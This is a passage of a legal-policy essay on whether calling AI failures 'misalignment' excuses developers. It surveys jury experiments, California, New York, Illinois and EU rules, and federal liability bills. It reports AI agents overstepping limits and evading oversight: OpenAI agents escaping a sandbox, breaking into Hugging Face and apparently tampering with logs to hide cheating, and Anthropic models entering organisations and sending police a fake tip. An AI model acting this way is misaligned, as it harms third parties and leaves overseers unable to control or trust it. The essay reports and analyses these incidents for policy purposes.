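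If people apply the same standard to the medication company, the label could reduce blame by making the company seem helpless, but it wouldn't make its duty to its patients seem weaker. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, similarly found that blame depended on whether the human or the machine had broken a norm, and that the more people blamed one, the less they blamed the other. A company could therefore be blamed less if only its model seemed to have done something wrong.

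People also exaggerate how much control others have. Experiments in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) found that observers blame a person more if she could in theory have taken over from an AI, even if she had no time to do so, as in a self-driving car crash. This helps to explain why human operators become moral crumple zones. The same tendency could increase blame for a company, because jurors who hear that it could have installed a filter or delayed the launch will find it easier to imagine a different outcome. The alignment label is most likely to help a company when nobody mentions those options.

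### The missing experiment

Researchers could isolate the label's effect by giving mock jurors the same facts about the medication chatbot and changing only whether one sentence calls the failure a product defect, misuse, a faulty set-up or an instance of the alignment problem. A fifth group would read no description, to show whether one label lowers blame or another raises it. With a few changes, the same design could test Easterly's belief that the term "product defect" makes software companies more accountable than "vulnerability" does.

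Every juror would need to know that the company had left out the filter, what the filter would have cost and how many injuries it would have prevented. Half the jurors would judge the claim of a patient whom the filter would have saved, and the other half the claim of a patient whom it would have missed. If the alignment label reduced what the company had to pay the first patient, jurors would be excusing a harm the company could have prevented, which is what the critics fear. If the label reduced only the second patient's award, it might just be drawing attention to a relevant fact.

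The researchers should measure blame both on separate scales and as shares of 100 per cent, because Joo got different results with the two methods. They should also ask how much compensation the patient should receive and whether the company deserves punitive damages, because jurors might think less badly of a company with an unsolved problem but still want it to pay for the whole injury.

Such an experiment would need about 1,350 people, nearly seven times as many as Nguyen and colleagues recruited. In Joo's Study 3, the difference in the company's share was about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. To detect an effect of that size reliably, researchers would need about 135 people in each group, and five descriptions and two patients make ten groups.

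Even that wouldn't reproduce a trial, where jurors hear both sides and deliberate together. If the company's lawyer called the failure an alignment problem, the patient's lawyer would call it a defect and point to the missing filter. Some of the mock jurors should hear both descriptions, because a label that reduces blame in a press release may have little effect once someone challenges it.

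## Do legislators treat misalignment as an excuse or as a duty?

Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone "may not assert" that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Other laws require developers to assess the risk of misaligned behaviour or report incidents of it, and a few bills would limit developers' liability when it causes a disaster.

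### A defence that nobody had won with

California legislators banned this defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), acknowledges that no defendant had yet succeeded with the defence. Its only example of an attempt is Air Canada's unsuccessful argument about its chatbot.

The bill's two opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that judges would exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. They didn't argue that companies should be able to blame their models. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), an amendment that September clarified which defences and evidence remain available. The final text preserves every other affirmative defence and all three kinds of evidence, including evidence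 about the fault of "any other person or entity".

AB 316 therefore leaves a company most of its arguments. The medication company can't tell a California jury that its chatbot decided by itself to encourage a dangerous dose. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen this, or that the patient would have taken the dose anyway. It can probably also argue that no feasible design would have prevented the injury, because that argument is about what the company could have built, not whether the chatbot acted independently. The company can therefore still call the failure an alignment problem to argue that it did everything anyone knows how to do, but not to blame the model instead of itself.

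AB 316's wording about comparative fault could have the unwelcome effect of shifting blame to patients. A chatbot isn't a person, and probably isn't an entity either, so a company can't ask the jury to assign it a share of the fault. But the company can ask the jury to assign a share to the patient, and Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors often shifted blame to the patient once they could no longer blame the AI. AB 316 doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't specify who should bear the share that a juror would have assigned to the AI.

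In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), the law's author calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail." The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the law, told the Senate committee that it was a "small step" that wouldn't make it easier for victims to prove their cases. The Initiative's description seems more accurate.

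### A risk to look for

European law addresses misalignment before anyone is hurt. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out how developers can meet them. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code lists "misalignment with human intent" among the sources of large-scale risk, as a tendency that a model may have, alongside "lawlessness" and unreliable performance.

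CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also examine the model's tendencies and how much human oversight it will have, and describe how each risk could lead to harm. A developer that called misalignment unsolved would be confirming that it had something to assess.

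But a developer can do all this and still release a misaligned model, because the code requires it to assess and manage the risk, not eliminate it. The code is also optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names loss of control among the risks that developers must address. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to models, require a developer to reduce a risk, and in serious cases ask for a recall. It can also fine a developer €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For now, the office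 prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues".

A victim would receive none of that money and would have to sue under the new Product Liability Directive or another part of national law.

Developers must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does hold, a claimant who obtained the report could use the facts in it, so a developer that fears lawsuits still has some reason to disclose as little as possible.

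### Three states, one definition

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws on frontier models: the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. They define frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework and explain how they assess catastrophic risks.

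None of the three laws defines "misalignment", but all of them describe what a badly misaligned model might do. It might evade the control of its developer or user. It might also, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Ramakrishnan proposed a similar comparison with human crimes to help victims win damages. In these laws, the comparison only helps decide which risks a developer has to assess, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

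The medication chatbot injures ten people a year, in ten separate conversations. These laws would hardly affect it, even if its model were large enough to count as a frontier model.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
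| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Who can seek the penalty | The attorney general | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Does the law let victims sue? | It gives them no such right | It expressly creates no such right | It expressly creates no such right |

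The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the lowest revenue at which the penalties apply. The European maximum for a company that size would be about fifteen times as much. New York's law originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The governor signed the lower figures into law on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

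SB 53 lets a safety employee sue a developer that retaliates against her for reporting a danger, and she can recover her lawyers' fees. It gives no comparable right to someone injured by a model. But all three laws leave existing remedies in place, so the injured person can still sue for negligence or over a defective product.

The published frameworks might help her with that claim. A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, and a jury may see this as evidence of carelessness. If a developer promised to monitor its internal tests but left the monitors off, the attorney general could also seek a penalty without showing that anyone was hurt. The laws also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it assures the public that it has such dangers under control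 while its researchers tell managers that it doesn't.

New York differs from California on excuses. The RAISE Act provides that nothing in it prevents a large developer from asserting that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe the governor as having tried to "dampen the sting of liability" by letting developers distinguish what they controlled from what third parties did. "Factor" is broad, and a developer could try to stretch it to cover the model's own autonomy or the state of alignment science. But the clause only keeps the RAISE Act from blocking that argument, and doesn't give courts a reason to accept it.

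Illinois goes furthest in checking what developers do. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls SB 315 the first such law to require independent audits. Auditors will have access to unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. They will check whether the company followed its framework and the other publication rules, not whether its models are aligned. The audits still partly address Ramakrishnan's worry that developers gain by not looking for dangers, since developers will find it harder to skip a promised test if an outsider is going to ask for the results. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

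### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it "expressly excludes" the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

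The text of SB 53 is more complicated than that. A developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

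KQED's first reason rules out the first three, because nobody died or was hurt, and nobody has reported losses anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth doesn't require an injury. It excludes tests, but only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

Some of the agents apparently did try to deceive OpenAI. Liu reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators in September that the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. OpenAI could reply that agents hunting for test answers didn't show an increased risk of catastrophe. California could answer that agents do show such a risk when they hide their actions from their developer while attacking another company. KQED may well be right that the law required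 no report, but the reason would have to be the high threshold for catastrophic risk, not a general exemption for tests.

New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so a similar break-in there would lead to the same argument, with a shorter reporting deadline. The European rule on serious cybersecurity breaches fits the break-in much better. However, the AI Act mainly covers models on the market, and the model most responsible was a research prototype.

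A report under SB 53 would also have gone to state officials in confidence. The public will see only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The law doesn't require a developer to notify the company its model attacked, and two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered hadn't noticed. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong but that the work wasn't finished. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into someone else's computers, and to tell the owner, would be an obvious next step.

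### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to keep AI safe is to make its creators pay for the harm it does (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). On its face, this position would hold developers responsible rather than excuse them.

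It works only if victims can win under existing law, which they often may not be able to do. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent might do something that would send a person to prison, and that current law might hold nobody liable for it. Hugging Face illustrates the problem, because the hacking statutes require intent and negligence law may not cover the kind of loss it suffered. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, adds that few precedents settle how developers and users should share responsibility.

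The administration has also made demands that resemble new rules. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" but specified no penalty. Ten days earlier, AI executives had signed a statement of safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

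A Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI" on 30 September. Its chairman, the Republican Josh Hawley, talked mostly about the companies, though critics of the alignment label might expect such a title to draw attention away from them. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product." He wanted the makers of recklessly built agents to be held responsible for the damage.

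Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. He told the senators that some models now reason partly in a form that humans can't follow, and that researchers have no reliable way to monitor this reasoning. He recommended independent evaluations throughout development and stronger monitoring, and didn't suggest that the problem excused anyone. The senators who were wary of new rules, such as Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, based their argument on the need to keep up with China rather than on the difficulty of alignment.

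Several bills would change who pays:

- The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people bring product liability claims in federal court. That would end the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A developer could still argue that no safer design was feasible.
- A bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
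- A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, so "nobody knows how to fix it" would be no answer to a claim.

Reports differ on how careless a developer would have to be to be held liable under the Hawley and Murphy bill. Before the bill was introduced, Roll Call described liability for "reckless design". Stanciuc later described liability for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which is closer to negligence. The difference could decide a case over an incident like OpenAI's. Leaving the monitors off looks like a failure to set reasonable limits, but proving recklessness would require evidence that somebody knew of the danger and ignored it.

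Developers are drafting legislation too. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Most tort law is state law, as is AB 316, so a broad override could limit liability without mentioning it.

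### Safety reports in exchange for a shield

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) on 4 February. The bill would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release, and publish a report on the model's test results.

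Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm could come from a weapon of mass destruction, or from a model that acted with "no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The shield would have covered the worst results of misalignment, even if the developer had been negligent. It wouldn't have affected a case like the Raines', which concerns a single death.

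Under the bill's threshold, a negligent developer would have owed full compensation if its model had injured 99 people but might have owed nothing if it had injured 100. Unlike SB 53, the bill didn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer might have tried to reach the threshold by adding up the harm from many smaller incidents.

A developer with a suitable protocol could also have qualified for the shield by agreeing to be bound by European requirements under the AI Act's code-of-practice provisions. Its commitment in Europe to look for misalignment would then have protected it in Illinois from liability for harm that misalignment caused. Five months after Cunningham introduced his bill, Illinois enacted SB 315, which imposes similar publication duties without a liability shield.

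There is a serious argument for shielding developers from lawsuits in exchange for proper testing, and it is strongest for catastrophes. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain a developer that a disaster would bankrupt anyway. The public would therefore lose less than it seems by giving up that threat, and the required testing would make people safer before a disaster, when it matters most. A shield could also weaken developers' incentive to stay ignorant, because they would have less to fear from their own test results.

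The argument depends on what the developer has to do in return, and SB 3444 required little. The developer would have written its own protocol, chosen its own danger thresholds and published only a "high-level summary" of its testing procedures. No outsider would have had to approve any of it, so a weak protocol would have earned the same protection as a strong one. In its analysis of AB 316, the California Senate Judiciary Committee objects more broadly that immunity relieves people of the need to act carefully and forces the injured to absorb losses they didn't cause.

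Suppose a similar exchange covered small-scale injuries from the medication chatbot. If the company only had to publish a protocol, it could leave out the $1 million filter and let patients bear $2 million of harm a year. If it had to install the filter, patients would bear $500,000 of harm a year, which a charge of five cents a conversation could cover. Only the second exchange would be worth considering, and only if the money from the charge went to the patients.

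California considered a milder version, SB 813, in 2025. A private body designated by the attorney general would certify models, and courts would presume that the developer of a certified model wasn't liable. Claimants could rebut that presumption, and someone other than the developer would set the standard. That is a better trade than SB 3444's, though certifiers that depend on developers' fees would have a reason to be lenient.

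Slee's argument about "liability laundering", in which a new category lets an industry escape old rules, lacked a statute as an example. SB 3444 comes closest to being one, because it created a special category for harm by models acting alone. But the bill never mentions alignment, and it contains no reasons for the liability shield. In the California and Senate debates, the people who talked about loss of control were mostly asking for more duties. SB 53's findings cite loss of control as a reason to legislate, while TechNet worried about evidence and the sceptical senators worried about China.

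A developer that openly asked for a liability shield because alignment is unsolved would be taking a risk. SB 3444 wouldn't have protected reckless developers, and after a disaster, a company that had told legislators it couldn't control its models would find it harder to deny that it had known the danger when it released the model.
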